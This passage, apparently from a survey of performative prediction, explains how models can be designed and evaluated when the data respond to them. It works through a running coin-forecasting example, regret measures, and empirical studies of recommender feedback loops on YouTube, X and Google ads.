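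Hu and colleagues conclude that unrestricted DRO allows too many kinds of change, since the worst case can give extra weight to exactly the cases that a classifier gets wrong. In their alternative, the designer sorts the data into groups, and only the proportions of the groups can change. They compared the methods on eight data sets, using the classes as groups. On Adult, a standard set of census records, ordinary training had an error rate of 15.3%, which rose to 30.4% under the worst change in proportions. Unrestricted DRO did almost the same, at 15.4% and 30.4%, while the version with groups had error rates of 18.7% and 19.1%. Compared with ordinary training, the version with groups has an error rate 3.4 points higher if the proportions stay the same and 11.3 points lower if they change as badly as possible, so its expected error is lower if the chance of such a change is above about 23%.

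## Whether the response can be learned from repeated deployment

The comparisons so far depend on how likely the designer thinks each response is. A designer who can deploy more than once may be able to learn which response occurs. The coin forecaster can do this with only two deployments, by announcing 0 for 100 tosses and 1 for the next 100, then subtracting the first share of 1s from the second. The difference estimates β, with a standard error of 0.058 if β is 0.4 and 0.071 if β is 0. These two values of β are more than five standard errors apart, so the forecaster will almost never confuse them.

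Like the 1,000 random forecasts described earlier, this experiment adds loss that later forecasts can make up if β is 0.4 but not if β is 0. But it needs only 200 tosses, and if β is 0.4, announcing 1 afterwards makes up the extra loss in another 67.

Ordinary retraining also produces data about β, but far less. A forecaster who announces 0.5 for 100 tosses and then retrains will announce about 0.7, and can estimate β by dividing the change in the share of 1s by the change in the forecast. Because the two forecasts are so close, the standard error of this estimate is 0.31. Matching the precision of the experiment would take about 28 times as many tosses.

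However, two forecasts cannot show whether the response is curved. The curved coin from earlier lands 1 with probability 0.5 when the forecast is 0 and 0.8 when it is 1, so a forecaster who assumed a straight line would estimate β at 0.3 and announce 0.875 instead of the optimal 1. At a third forecast of 0.5, the coin would land 1 with probability 0.6, while the straight line predicts 0.65. The forecaster would need about 550 tosses at each of the three forecasts before that gap was twice its standard error.

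### What gets in the way of the experiment

The coin responds immediately and in the same way in both batches, and a bad forecast has no lasting effect on it, but few institutions can count on any of these conditions.

Suppose the coin's chance of landing 1 moves only halfway to its new level during the batch after a change of forecast. The forecaster then sees 50% in the first batch and 70% in the second, and estimates β at 0.2. The standard error is still about 0.07, so the forecaster can't see the mistake in the data. The forecaster announces 0.667, which has a long-run risk of 0.189, although another forecast has a risk of only 0.1.

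Waiting longer before measuring would solve this, but it gives other things time to change. If the coin's chance of landing 1 rises by 0.1 between the batches for unrelated reasons, the estimate of β rises by 0.1 too. Experimenters usually protect against such drift by alternating quickly between the two forecasts, but a slow response rules that out. A bank could instead score some applicants with one model and some with another during the same months. But applicants talk to each other, and many models apply to everybody at once. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) calls random assignment and control groups luxuries that institutions often lack when they deploy a model system-wide.

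Deployments are also scarce. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, note that a large social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Such a platform can gather more observations much more easily than it can add deployments.

Exploration can also harm people. The two-forecast experiment works well because 0 and 1 are extreme forecasts, but extreme models are the most likely to do harm. For example, a hospital that wanted to measure how its mortality predictions affect treatment would learn most by issuing predictions it believed to be false.

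### From a trial group to everyone

A designer can limit the harm by trying the model on a small group first. Rodemann and colleagues ask what the designer can learn from such a trial. In one example, a company tests a new route-planning model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. The trial drivers change their routes in response to the model, and the company retrains it on the altered data. When the company releases the model, the other drivers respond as well. The predictions can therefore affect the sample, the population or both. Earlier work on performative prediction had mostly studied effects on the population alone.

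Their central bound limits how far the sample's data can move over T rounds of retraining, measured by Wasserstein distance:

distance ≤ (gᵀ − 1)/(g − 1) × (m/n)^(1/p) × D, where g = ε(1 + L_a)

Here n is the number of people in the sample, m is the largest number whose data change in any one round, and D is the greatest possible distance between two data points. The exponent depends on p, the order of the Wasserstein distance. The growth factor g combines ε, which measures how sensitive the data are to the model and to their own previous state, with L_a, the most the best-fitting model can change per unit change in the data.

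The growth factor g determines whether retraining compounds the shift. For the coin with β = 0.4, ε is 0.4 and L_a is 1, so g is 0.8 and the first term never exceeds 5, however many times the forecaster retrains. If g were 1, the term would equal the number of rounds. If g were 1.2, it would reach 26 after ten rounds and keep growing exponentially.

Sampling error vanishes as n grows, but the part of the bound that depends on m/n stays the same if 3% of people react in both a small trial and a large one. Rodemann and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between changing people and learning from them. When a job centre helps more of its clients, for example, their records become a poorer guide to clients it has not yet seen. This trade-off applies to learning about people as they were before the model was deployed. A strong reaction can help in learning how they respond, since a β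 of 0.4 is easier to detect than a β of 0.04.

#### When the trial misleads

In the worst case the bounds allow, people in the sample behave as the model predicts, while the wider population does the opposite. For example, trial drivers trust the app and behave as it predicts, so the model looks better after each round of retraining, but drivers in the rest of the Bay Area then do the opposite of what it predicts.

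For the coin, this would mean a trial coin with β = 0.4 and a real one with β = −0.4. Retraining on the trial coin gives a forecast of 0.833, with a risk of 0.139. The same forecast makes the real coin land on 1 in only 16.7% of tosses, so its risk there is 0.583.

The mathematics resembles distributionally robust optimisation, except that the designer estimates the radius of the uncertainty set from the share of the sample that reacted, instead of choosing it in advance. This combines the adversarial and stochastic approaches, because the designer learns the size of the response from data and assumes the worst about its direction.

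Rodemann and colleagues take m/n as an estimate of the population's response rate, but do not use the sample to infer the direction of the response. This is very cautious, because a random sample should resemble the population both in how many people react and in which direction. The response-rate estimate also depends on random sampling, which a trial confined to San Francisco does not provide.

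#### German job seekers

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the bounds with records from Germany's Federal Employment Agency. Many employment services predict who is likely to stay unemployed and offer those people job training. If the training works, those people find jobs and the predictions turn out to be false.

The researchers took 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012 and compared their initial records with their records 14 days later. At least one feature had changed for 1,816 of them, or 3%. According to the bound, a model refitted to the later records would, with 95% confidence, have a loss on the original population at most 0.3 higher than on its training data. Sampling error accounts for 0.01 of the 0.3 and the reactions for 0.29.

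A gap of 0.3 is large, since predicting a 50% chance for everyone gives a logistic loss of 0.69. The researchers' models ranked job seekers only modestly better than chance, so a gap of that size could easily make them worse than that constant prediction. The constants in the paper's appendix also appear to imply a higher figure. Putting them into the formula as proved gives about 0.9 for the reactions and 0.2 for sampling error, which together exceed the constant prediction's total loss.

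The records did not include predictions, either. The count of 1,816 covers everyone whose data changed within two weeks, whatever the reason. The researchers set the sensitivity ε equal to m/n without measuring it. They call the exercise only an illustration, because a real application would need historical records of predictions, which are usually unavailable.

A second exercise simulated an agency that trained between 1% and 50% of 41,585 job seekers, and assumed that everyone trained found work. The bound rises with the share trained, as the trade-off suggests. But with the constants used, the part of the bound due to reactions is already 5.6 when only 1% are trained, eight times the loss from guessing 50%. The exercise therefore shows the direction of the effect in the bound, but almost nothing about the size of the error an agency should expect.

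#### What altered samples are good for

Each round of retraining on altered data weakens the guarantee for the resulting model, but it also shows how many people respond. Rodemann and colleagues therefore recommend deploying the initial model, fitted before anyone responded, and using the later rounds only to estimate the response rate.

Suppose a trial has 1,000 users, and 60, 30 and 30 of them react in three successive rounds. Taking the worst round alone, the designer can be 95% confident that at most 7.2% of the population would react. Pooling the rounds lowers the limit to 4.6%, which tightens the guarantee for the initial model. (The calculation treats the three rounds as 3,000 independent observations, although the same 1,000 people appear in each, so the true limit is probably higher.)

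The model with the tightest guarantee may not perform best. The coin forecaster's initial model forecasts 0.5 and has a risk of 0.25, well above the 0.139 that retraining would reach. The response rate also doesn't show the direction of the response. Announcing 0.5 changes the chance of a 1 by 0.2 whether β is 0.4 or −0.4, so the two coins have the same response rate even though they require very different forecasts. The trial data do show the direction, and a designer who assumes that the population will respond in the same way can fit a response model to those data.

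### Regret when the data respond

A designer who doesn't know how people will respond can use online learning, which updates the model as data arrive and needs no separate experiment. The theory guarantees low regret even if an opponent picks the data. But ordinary regret compares the designer's choices with alternatives on the data that actually occurred, so it doesn't account for how people would have responded to those alternatives.

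Suppose β is 0.4 and the forecaster announces 0.833 throughout. No fixed forecast has a lower loss on the resulting tosses, so the regret is zero. But announcing 1 throughout would have produced different tosses and a lower loss.

| Forecast announced | Average loss | Regret on the same tosses | Regret if the coin can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.833 | 0.139 | 0 | 0.039 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0 |

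The value 0.9 would fit the tosses at 1 better, so an algorithm that minimises ordinary regret will drift back to 0.833, as retraining does. Its loss will rise while its regret falls.

*Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2019) shows that the two measures can conflict just as badly in strategic classification. The measure in the last column, which the paper calls Stackelberg regret, compares the designer's loss with the loss the best fixed classifier would have had if people had been responding to it. The paper's example has two spam filters, here called A and B, and senders who can alter their emails slightly. The table gives both filters' error rates on the emails senders write in response to A and on those they write in response to B.

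| | Emails written for filter A | Emails written for filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 20% | 90% |
| Filter B | 5% | 25% |

Filter A is the better one to deploy, since its error rate when deployed is 20% and B's is 25%. But B makes fewer errors than A on the emails collected under either filter. A designer who deploys A sees that B would have been wrong on only 5% of the same emails. After switching to B, they see that A would have been wrong on 90%, and conclude that the switch was right. In this example, any sequence of choices that makes either ordinary or Stackelberg regret per round tend to zero makes the other regret grow in proportion to time.

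Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm, Grinder, that keeps Stackelberg regret low when the designer knows how far anyone can change their data. If a bank knows that applicants can change their scores by at most 0.5, and it sees a score of 0.3, then the original score was at most 0.8 and the applicant could not have reached more than 1.3. The bank can infer that a threshold of 1.5 would have rejected this applicant, without having tried it. Grinder uses such inferences to rule out poor classifiers, and its regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. The original data may be chosen adversarially, but the designer must know the limit on how far people can change it, and so must have learned part of the response already.

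### Opponents who remember

The senders in that example react only to the current filter. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, consider opponents who can react to everything the player has done. Let f_t be the loss function in round t, which may depend on all the player's choices X₁ to X_t. Policy regret is

E[Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_t)] − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y)

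The second term is the loss the player would have suffered by choosing y from the start, with the opponent reacting to those choices. Ordinary regret instead uses f_t(X₁, …, X_{t−1}, y) for this term. Arora and colleagues describe this as a peculiar situation in which the opponent reacts to the player's real choices while the player secretly makes different ones.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) points out that ordinary regret ignores how even an opponent with a very short memory would have reacted to a different action. An algorithm can exploit this. If some action always provokes such an opponent into giving every action in the next round the highest possible loss, repeating that action keeps ordinary regret low, because no alternative looks any better.

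Policy regret is the better measure, but no algorithm can keep it low against every opponent. Any algorithm chooses some action y in the first round with a probability p above zero. The opponent can assign zero loss to every action in the first round, then in every later round assign every action a loss of 1 if the first action was y and 0 otherwise. The algorithm's expected loss is then p in each round after the first, while always choosing any other action would have led to no loss. With ten actions, the algorithm must choose at least one of them with a probability of 10% or more, so the opponent can impose an expected loss of at least 0.1 in each later round. Ordinary regret is still zero, because all actions have the same loss within each round.

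A lender whose first model permanently drives away good applicants is in a similar position. The lender may learn from later data what went wrong, but it cannot bring the applicants back. Learning from repeated deployment requires the effects of mistakes to fade, so this lender has to treat its first deployment as a one-shot decision, as in the previous section.

#### When mistakes wear off

Arora and colleagues show that a player can learn if the opponent remembers only a fixed number of past rounds. The player holds each choice for a batch of rounds and gives the learning algorithm only the batch's average loss. In the first few rounds of a batch, the opponent is still reacting to the previous choice. After that, the losses are the same as if the player had made the current choice all along. Longer batches waste a smaller share of rounds on the transition but leave fewer chances to learn.

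For an algorithm whose ordinary regret grows as √T over T rounds, the best batch length is about T^(1/3), and policy regret then grows as T^(2/3). If constants are ignored, a million rounds would be split into 10,000 batches of 100, and the average policy regret per round would be 0.01, compared with 0.001 for ordinary regret. The designer does not need to know the length of the opponent's memory if it is shorter than a batch, although a longer memory raises the regret.

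In practice, the response to a past decision more often fades than stops, as when a loan applicant's old credit cards matter a little less each year. *Online Convex Optimization with Unbounded Memory* (Kumar, Dean and Kleinberg, 2022) allows the loss to depend on the entire history of decisions, provided that the influence of old ones shrinks fast enough. It summarises the strength of the memory in a number H and proves that policy regret over T rounds grows as √(HT), which no algorithm can improve on in the worst case. If each past decision keeps 90% of its influence from one round to the next, H is 90. If it keeps 99%, H is 9,900, which raises the bound at least tenfold.

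Kumar and colleagues include an online version of performative prediction among their applications. Their learner knows exactly how past decisions carry over into the present, and only the losses are adversarial. They leave the case where the carry-over is unknown to future work. Their result therefore helps a designer who has already measured how the response fades, but that measurement can easily go wrong, as the slow coin example showed.

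People may also be learning while the designer learns about them. *Strategic Classification* and much of the work that followed assume that people respond to each rule with their best response. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) considers a designer who does not know what an opponent wants and must find the best rule to commit to through repeated play. In one game, the number of rounds needed grows only polynomially with the number of actions if the opponent uses a sophisticated learning method that leaves no gain from consistently swapping one action for another. It grows exponentially against simpler learners, who favour whatever has done best on average so far. Simpler learners can be harder to learn about because their reaction to a new rule also depends on their memory of all the old ones.

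### What online algorithms do achieve

Even when the data respond to the model, low ordinary regret guarantees that the randomised retraining of Farina and Perdomo, described earlier, is stable. The proof relies on the worst-case assumptions of online learning theory, under which regret guarantees hold even if an opponent sees the model before choosing the data. A population that responds to a deployed model also produces its data after seeing the model, so the guarantees cover any response. The random noise in each round's data averages out across rounds.

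The same argument works when several institutions affect each other's data. Earlier results for competing navigation apps or banks required each institution's influence to be weak, and the requirement became stricter as more institutions joined. Farina and Perdomo require only that each institution run a low-regret algorithm on its own data. They also extend the result to responses that depend on the whole history of deployed models. In that case, the designer gets a stable sequence of models, meaning that no single fixed model would have done better on the data the sequence produced.

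These guarantees have the same weakness as ordinary regret. Filter B is stable with an error rate of 25%, although filter A would have had 20%, and the coin forecaster is stable at 0.833. Brown and colleagues noted in 2020 that regret lacks a clear interpretation when the adversary can adapt.

#### How many deployments stability takes

In their newer paper, Farina and Perdomo ask how few deployments are enough. Their method resembles a bisection search. In the coin example, the designer announces 0.5, sees 70% of tosses land 1, and rules out every lower forecast. The designer then announces 0.75, sees 80%, and rules out everything below that. At 0.875, the designer sees 85% and rules out everything above. Each deployment removes half of the remaining range. With many parameters, each deployment rules out part of the space of models, and the algorithm then combines the deployed models into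 a stable mixture.

The method needs about d × log(1/ε) deployments to get a model with d parameters within ε of stability, where ε is the remaining gain from switching to another model, not the sensitivity. With ten parameters and an ε of 0.01, that is about 46 deployments, leaving out constants and smaller factors. Online gradient descent, which adjusts the model slightly after each deployment, needs about 10,000 for a general convex loss, or about 650 if the loss is strongly convex. The new method also needs around 100,000 observations for a general convex loss, so it suits a platform with plenty of data and few chances to deploy. Farina and Perdomo prove that when ε is small enough, no method can do much better in the worst case.

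At 36 deployments a year, 46 deployments would take about 15 months. A model with 1,000 parameters would need about 4,600, which would take more than a century. That is also more than gradient descent would need with a strongly convex loss. The method is therefore practical mainly for small models. All of these deployments lead only to stability, whereas the coin forecaster needed just two to estimate β and find the optimum, because they assumed that the response was a straight line.

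### Algorithms for both kinds of world

A designer who cannot tell whether the data are stochastic or adversarial might look for an algorithm that does well in either case. *The best of both worlds* (2012) gave one for bandit problems, in which the player sees only the loss of the option chosen. With two options whose average losses differ by Δ, and ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret after n rounds is roughly √n if an opponent sets the losses and roughly 1/Δ if they are random draws from fixed distributions. For 10,000 rounds and a difference of 0.1, these come to about 100 and 10. In the simplified version of the result, the adversarial figure assumes an opponent who fixes the losses for every round in advance and so cannot react to the player's choices.

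Auer and Chiang (2016), in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*, came closer to the best possible rates in both settings, but for pseudo-regret, which is a weaker measure than expected regret. Pseudo-regret compares the player with the single option that has the lowest expected loss, while expected regret compares the player with whichever option turned out best in each run. Auer and Chiang prove that no algorithm can combine the best stochastic rate, which grows as log n, with expected regret of about √n against an opponent who reacts. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) points out that a limit on pseudo-regret does not limit expected regret.

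Whether these guarantees hold when the data react to forecasts depends on how much past forecasts affect the response. If the coin responds only to the current forecast, each forecast has a fixed average loss, called its performative risk. A forecaster who treats 0, 0.5 and 1 as three options and learns only from the loss of the one announced then has an ordinary stochastic problem. When β is 0.4, the average losses of the three options are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 respectively, and the algorithm will settle on 1. The guarantee holds in full because the algorithm never scores an option on tosses made under another option.

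If the response has memory, the loss from announcing 1 depends on what the forecaster announced before, and the guarantee limits only ordinary regret. The 2012 algorithm tests whether the losses look like draws from fixed distributions. A slow response could fail that test, and the algorithm would then treat a change it had caused as adversarial. Holding each forecast for a long batch reduces the problem, but a platform with a few dozen deployments a year would have too few batches for either guarantee to be useful.

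## How recommender systems change their users

A recommender system chooses what each user sees, the user clicks on some of it, and engineers train the next version on those clicks. If a news site shows a user more political articles, it collects more political clicks, and the next version may show that user even more politics. Platforms have run this loop on large audiences for years, and researchers have tested parts of it on real people. Their results help show whether users respond predictably enough for a designer to learn the response, and whether preparing for the worst response would have protected anyone.

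### Three explanations for the same clicks

Suppose half of a site's readers are keen on politics and click on 80% of the political articles they see, while the other half click on 20%. If every reader sees the same number of political articles, the average click rate on them is 50%. A year after the site installs a recommender, the average click rate in its log is 70%. Any of three changes could have caused the rise.

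| What changed | How it changed | Political articles clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sample | Keen readers now see five times as many political articles as the others | 70% |
| The mix of users | Four fifths of the other readers have left | 70% |
| Readers' tastes | The other readers now click on 60% of political articles | 70% |

In the first case nobody has changed. In the second the site has lost readers, but those who stayed have the same tastes as before. Tastes have changed only in the third. The distribution map does not distinguish the three cases because it describes only the data that appear after deployment. The coin example avoids this problem because there is only one coin and the forecaster sees every toss, so a lasting change in the share of 1s must be a change in the coin.

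An engineer can test the first explanation by showing randomly chosen articles to a small random group of readers, and the second by following the same readers over time. To test the third, the engineer also needs a comparison group, because interest in politics rises before an election regardless of what the recommender does.

### Correcting the sample

Methods for debiasing logged data mostly address the first explanation. A standard method weights each article in the log by one divided by its probability of being shown to that reader. Suppose the recommender shows a political article on half of keen readers' visits and a tenth of other readers' visits, so the weights are 2 and 10. In 100 visits, keen readers see 50 political articles and click on 40, which count as 80 clicks out of 100. In another 100 visits, other readers see 10 and click on 2, which count as 20 out of 100. The weighted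 average is 50%, as it was before the recommender was introduced. If readers had left or changed their tastes instead, the weighted average would still be 70%, and the engineer would know to look for another explanation.

The stochastic approach suits this part of the shift unusually well because the platform sets the probabilities and can record them. Minimax design would give up accuracy to guard against worst-case probabilities when the platform already has the actual ones. But weighting can't recover what readers think of articles the system never shows them, and it is unreliable for articles it rarely shows, where a single click may count as hundreds.

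A correction also changes the next recommendations, and therefore the next round of data. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, looked for studies that tested corrections through repeated retraining or on live users. Of the 347 papers they screened, 24 qualified. They cite an earlier survey in which 115 of 127 studies tested only offline, without updating the model, and simulations in which corrections that worked at first failed after many rounds. More than half of the 24 studies measured only performance, such as click rates, and not fairness.

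### What simulations of the loop assume

Early simulations suggested that feedback loops narrow what people consume. In 2018 Allison Chaney and colleagues reported that training a recommender on data shaped by earlier recommendations makes users more alike and serves them less well. In 2019 Ray Jiang and colleagues described "degenerate feedback loops", in which the system reinforces its own choices and narrows what users see. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) argues that unrealistic assumptions have weakened many such simulations. Some rely on ratings, which most users never give, and some never retrain the recommender.

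Their own simulation starts from the real purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening records of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. For each new choice, a simulated user has a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, of picking from the recommender's top 20 items. Otherwise the user picks from a list in which 40% of the items are generally popular, 40% come from the user's own history and 20% are unfamiliar. The researchers retrained eight types of recommender every month for two simulated years.

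At the end of the two years, Last.fm users with higher adoption rates spread their listening more evenly over the artists they played. On Amazon this effect was small, but purchases became concentrated on fewer products. With one recommender, SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient of purchases (0 if all products sell equally, near 1 if a few products account for almost all sales) was 0.71 when nobody followed the recommendations and 0.95 when everybody did. Other researchers had reported the same paradox, in which each person's consumption becomes more varied while the population's becomes less varied.

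Barlacchi and colleagues then followed each simulation month by month and found that individual diversity fell steadily at every adoption rate, which they attribute to the feedback loop. But the adoption rates they list include zero, where users ignore the recommender entirely, so recommendations cannot be the whole cause. The assumption that 40% of a user's options come from their own history would produce repetition by itself. Their measure also captures only how evenly people divide their consumption among the items they have tried, so someone who plays a single artist all year would count as perfectly diverse.

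The concentration of purchases is better evidence of the recommender's effect, because it grew with the adoption rate. A designer could also have avoided it without giving up accuracy by choosing SGL, which was more accurate in initial tests than the three recommenders that concentrated Amazon purchases most sharply. Those three had much milder effects on Last.fm, so a response model fitted to shoppers could make poor predictions for a music service.

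#### Simulated opinions

Other simulations let recommendations change what people think. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, give each of 500 users an opinion x between −1 and 1. At each of 1,000 steps, the recommender shows each user a video with a stance s, and the user watches a fraction w of it. The new opinion is

0.9 × [w × s + (1 − w) × x] + 0.1 × (original opinion)

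Users watch more of a video if they agree with it, and the recommender learns from what they watch and like.

When the population began with mostly neutral opinions, a recommender that strongly favoured what had already engaged each user increased polarisation by 34% and a measure of extreme opinions by 69%. When the population began polarised, it became slightly less polarised. Videos that went viral reduced polarisation because everyone saw the same thing.

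These results depend on the assumption that users respond very strongly to each video. Under the formula, a user who starts at 0.2 and sees a video with a stance of 1 watches 73% of it and moves to 0.73, so one video turns a mild supporter into a strong one. Davidson and Ye repeated their simulations with users who were much harder to influence and saw similar but weaker patterns. The simulations can therefore suggest which populations are more vulnerable, but measuring the size of the effect requires experiments on people.

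### Altered recommendations on a copy of YouTube

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a YouTube-like website with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three experiments with about 2,500 Americans each, participants watched a first video and then chose up to four more, each from a list of four recommendations. Some participants got balanced lists, with two videos on each side of the issue, while others got slanted lists, in which three of the four videos agreed with the one they had just watched. They all answered questions about their views a week before the session and immediately after it. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

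Compared with balanced lists, the slanted lists raised the share of liberal videos in what liberals watched by 6 percentage points and lowered it in what conservatives watched by 12 points. Choosing at random from the slanted lists would have shifted viewing by about 12 points. An engineer who saw only the viewing log might conclude that conservatives had come to like conservative videos more, when the change in what the site offered was enough to explain the shift.

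Attitudes hardly changed on the researchers' scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The experiments could reliably detect a change of 0.02 to 0.04, and most of the estimated effects of slanted lists were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. The choice of first video did affect moderates' views, so the sessions were long enough to change some opinions. A fourth experiment assigned people to sequences of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at one level, and again found no substantial effect. The four experiments had 8,883 participants in total.

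For a single session, then, it makes sense for a designer to assume that tastes are fixed and that people choose from what they are offered. A minimax designer who feared persuasion would give everyone balanced lists, which would protect people from a change that mostly did not happen and would affect viewing time unevenly. With balanced rather than slanted lists, moderates who started with a liberal video watched for 7.3 minutes less in one experiment, while moderates who started with a conservative video watched for 4.9 minutes more in another. On a real platform, differences that large could also change who comes back, which is the second explanation in the news example.

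### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, which show posts from followed accounts, newest first. The political content of the feeds changed substantially and people used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on political attitudes or polarisation. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suspected that switching an algorithm off is a poor test of what happens when people first encounter it.

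In the summer of 2023, researchers paid 4,965 American users of X to use a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The table gives the effects in percentage points, each compared with users who kept their old feed.

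| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column is. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how they felt about the two parties.

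The last row of the table suggests why the effects differ. The algorithm showed people more conservative posts and more posts by political activists. Some users followed the accounts behind these posts and kept seeing their posts after the algorithm was turned off. Gauthier and colleagues compared the chronological feeds that participants would have seen at the end of the study. Among people who had started with the chronological feed, those who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who had not.

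Users' response here depends on their history, as it does for the loan applicants who keep their credit cards after the bank changes its model. The same chronological feed produced different data depending on what people had used before, so no distribution map D(θ) can describe the response. A designer who estimated the response only by switching the algorithm off would wrongly conclude that users did not respond. The coin would behave this way if its chance of landing 1 rose with the forecast but did not fall when the forecast came down again.

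Learning the response would therefore require experiments in both directions, and the estimate would still be rough. Across all the questions on policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved opinion to the right by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). That estimate comes from only about 1,200 people, who had chosen the chronological feed before the study. People who make that choice may react differently to an algorithm, though adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not change the result.

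A cautious platform would have avoided the shift in users' views by keeping new users on a chronological feed, but it would have missed the 0.14 standard deviation rise in engagement that came with switching the algorithm on. Switching the algorithm off later would have had little effect on anyone's views, at least within seven weeks.

A designer can also guard against one kind of content and leave the rest of the feed personalised. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a browser extension that intercepted X's algorithmic feed in batches of 35 posts and reordered the political ones. Gauthier and colleagues report that moving posts with partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down affected people's feelings towards the parties, whereas switching the whole algorithm on or off had not. As in the image-recognition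 experiments, a designer who knows which harm to expect can use a much smaller uncertainty set.

### When clicks misstate what people want

A feed that misreads people's reactions can show them things they dislike without changing their tastes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compares Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological one. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to political opponents (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17). These figures describe readers' reactions to particular tweets, not lasting changes in attitude.

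Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and compared the answers with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted among those posts correlated at −0.15 with the users' own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

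Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are partly responsible. People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to posts that annoy them. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If a user argues with a post, the system may therefore show them more posts like it, giving them more to argue with. The researchers have not tested this causally, and observed only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people.

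The fault may be misspecification. The system treats a reply as a sign that the user wants more of the same, and a larger log of replies would not correct this. A minimax design that measured loss by the same engagement would not correct it either, because it would guard against losing angry replies as well as welcome ones. The designer needs a better account of why people reply, and researchers who model what people want take this approach.

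### What short experiments cannot show

Liu and colleagues stress that their experiments cannot rule out effects from months or years of watching, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. They studied two issues on which many people already had opinions, and they began the experiments after YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019.

The long-run effect depends on how quickly each session's influence fades. Suppose a slanted session moves a viewer by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is near the limit of what the experiments could detect. If half of the effect fades before the next session, the total levels off at 0.04. If nothing fades, ten sessions move the viewer by 0.2. A survey taken immediately after one session can't distinguish between these outcomes because it doesn't measure fading. Worst-case reasoning is most defensible under this kind of uncertainty, but a designer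 who prepared for influence that never fades would restrict almost any recommender.

Comparing group averages can also hide change in individuals. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, cite a theoretical result that recommendations can influence every user's opinion while the population's distribution of opinions stays the same, as could happen if equal numbers of people moved in opposite directions. In their own model, users can limit their drift by clicking less, but friends who keep clicking still influence them. An experiment that randomises individuals would then underestimate the effect, because the influence also reaches people in the comparison group.

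Most experiments also leave out the feedback from users to the recommender. Liu and colleagues collected their YouTube recommendations in advance, so participants' clicks did not affect what later participants saw. On X, there were too few participants to noticeably influence the algorithm's training. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) includes this feedback on a small scale, with hundreds of people whose activity changed the rankings during the experiment. It finds harm from both engagement-based ranking and personalisation. People who post also adapt to what the algorithm promotes, and an experiment that alters only readers' feeds does not capture this.

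### How Google measured ad blindness

Advertising offers the clearest case of a company learning how its users respond and acting on it. People who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads, which Google's researchers call ads blindness, while people who see good ones become more willing to click, which they call ads sightedness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how the researchers measured both effects on Google's search pages.

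An ordinary trial would show one group of users more ads than another for several months and compare their clicks. But the immediate effect of having more ads to click on is much larger than the effect of users' learning, and it varies with the season and with other changes to the system. The researchers found it "basically impossible" to separate the two effects by modelling.

They instead showed both groups the same ads for a while after the trial, so any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what each group had seen before. This gave a result only at the end, so they added a second comparison. Each day, a new random set of users saw the larger number of ads for that day only. These users saw the same pages as the long-term group but had almost always seen the usual number of ads before. The difference in how often the two groups clicked on any day showed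 how much the long-term group had learned by then.

The researchers followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. Each time, users' average willingness to click moved towards a new level along a curve close to

change after t days = L × (1 − e^(−kt))

where L is the eventual change and k is the speed of learning. L differed from one change to another, but a single k fitted all ten reasonably well. This makes a short trial much more informative. Suppose k were 0.01 and clicking had fallen by 3% after 90 days. The curve would be 59% complete by then, so the eventual fall would be about 5%. The forecaster who watched a slow coin move halfway and put β at 0.2 lacked exactly this number. Knowing that the coin was halfway there, they could have doubled the estimate and found the true 0.4.

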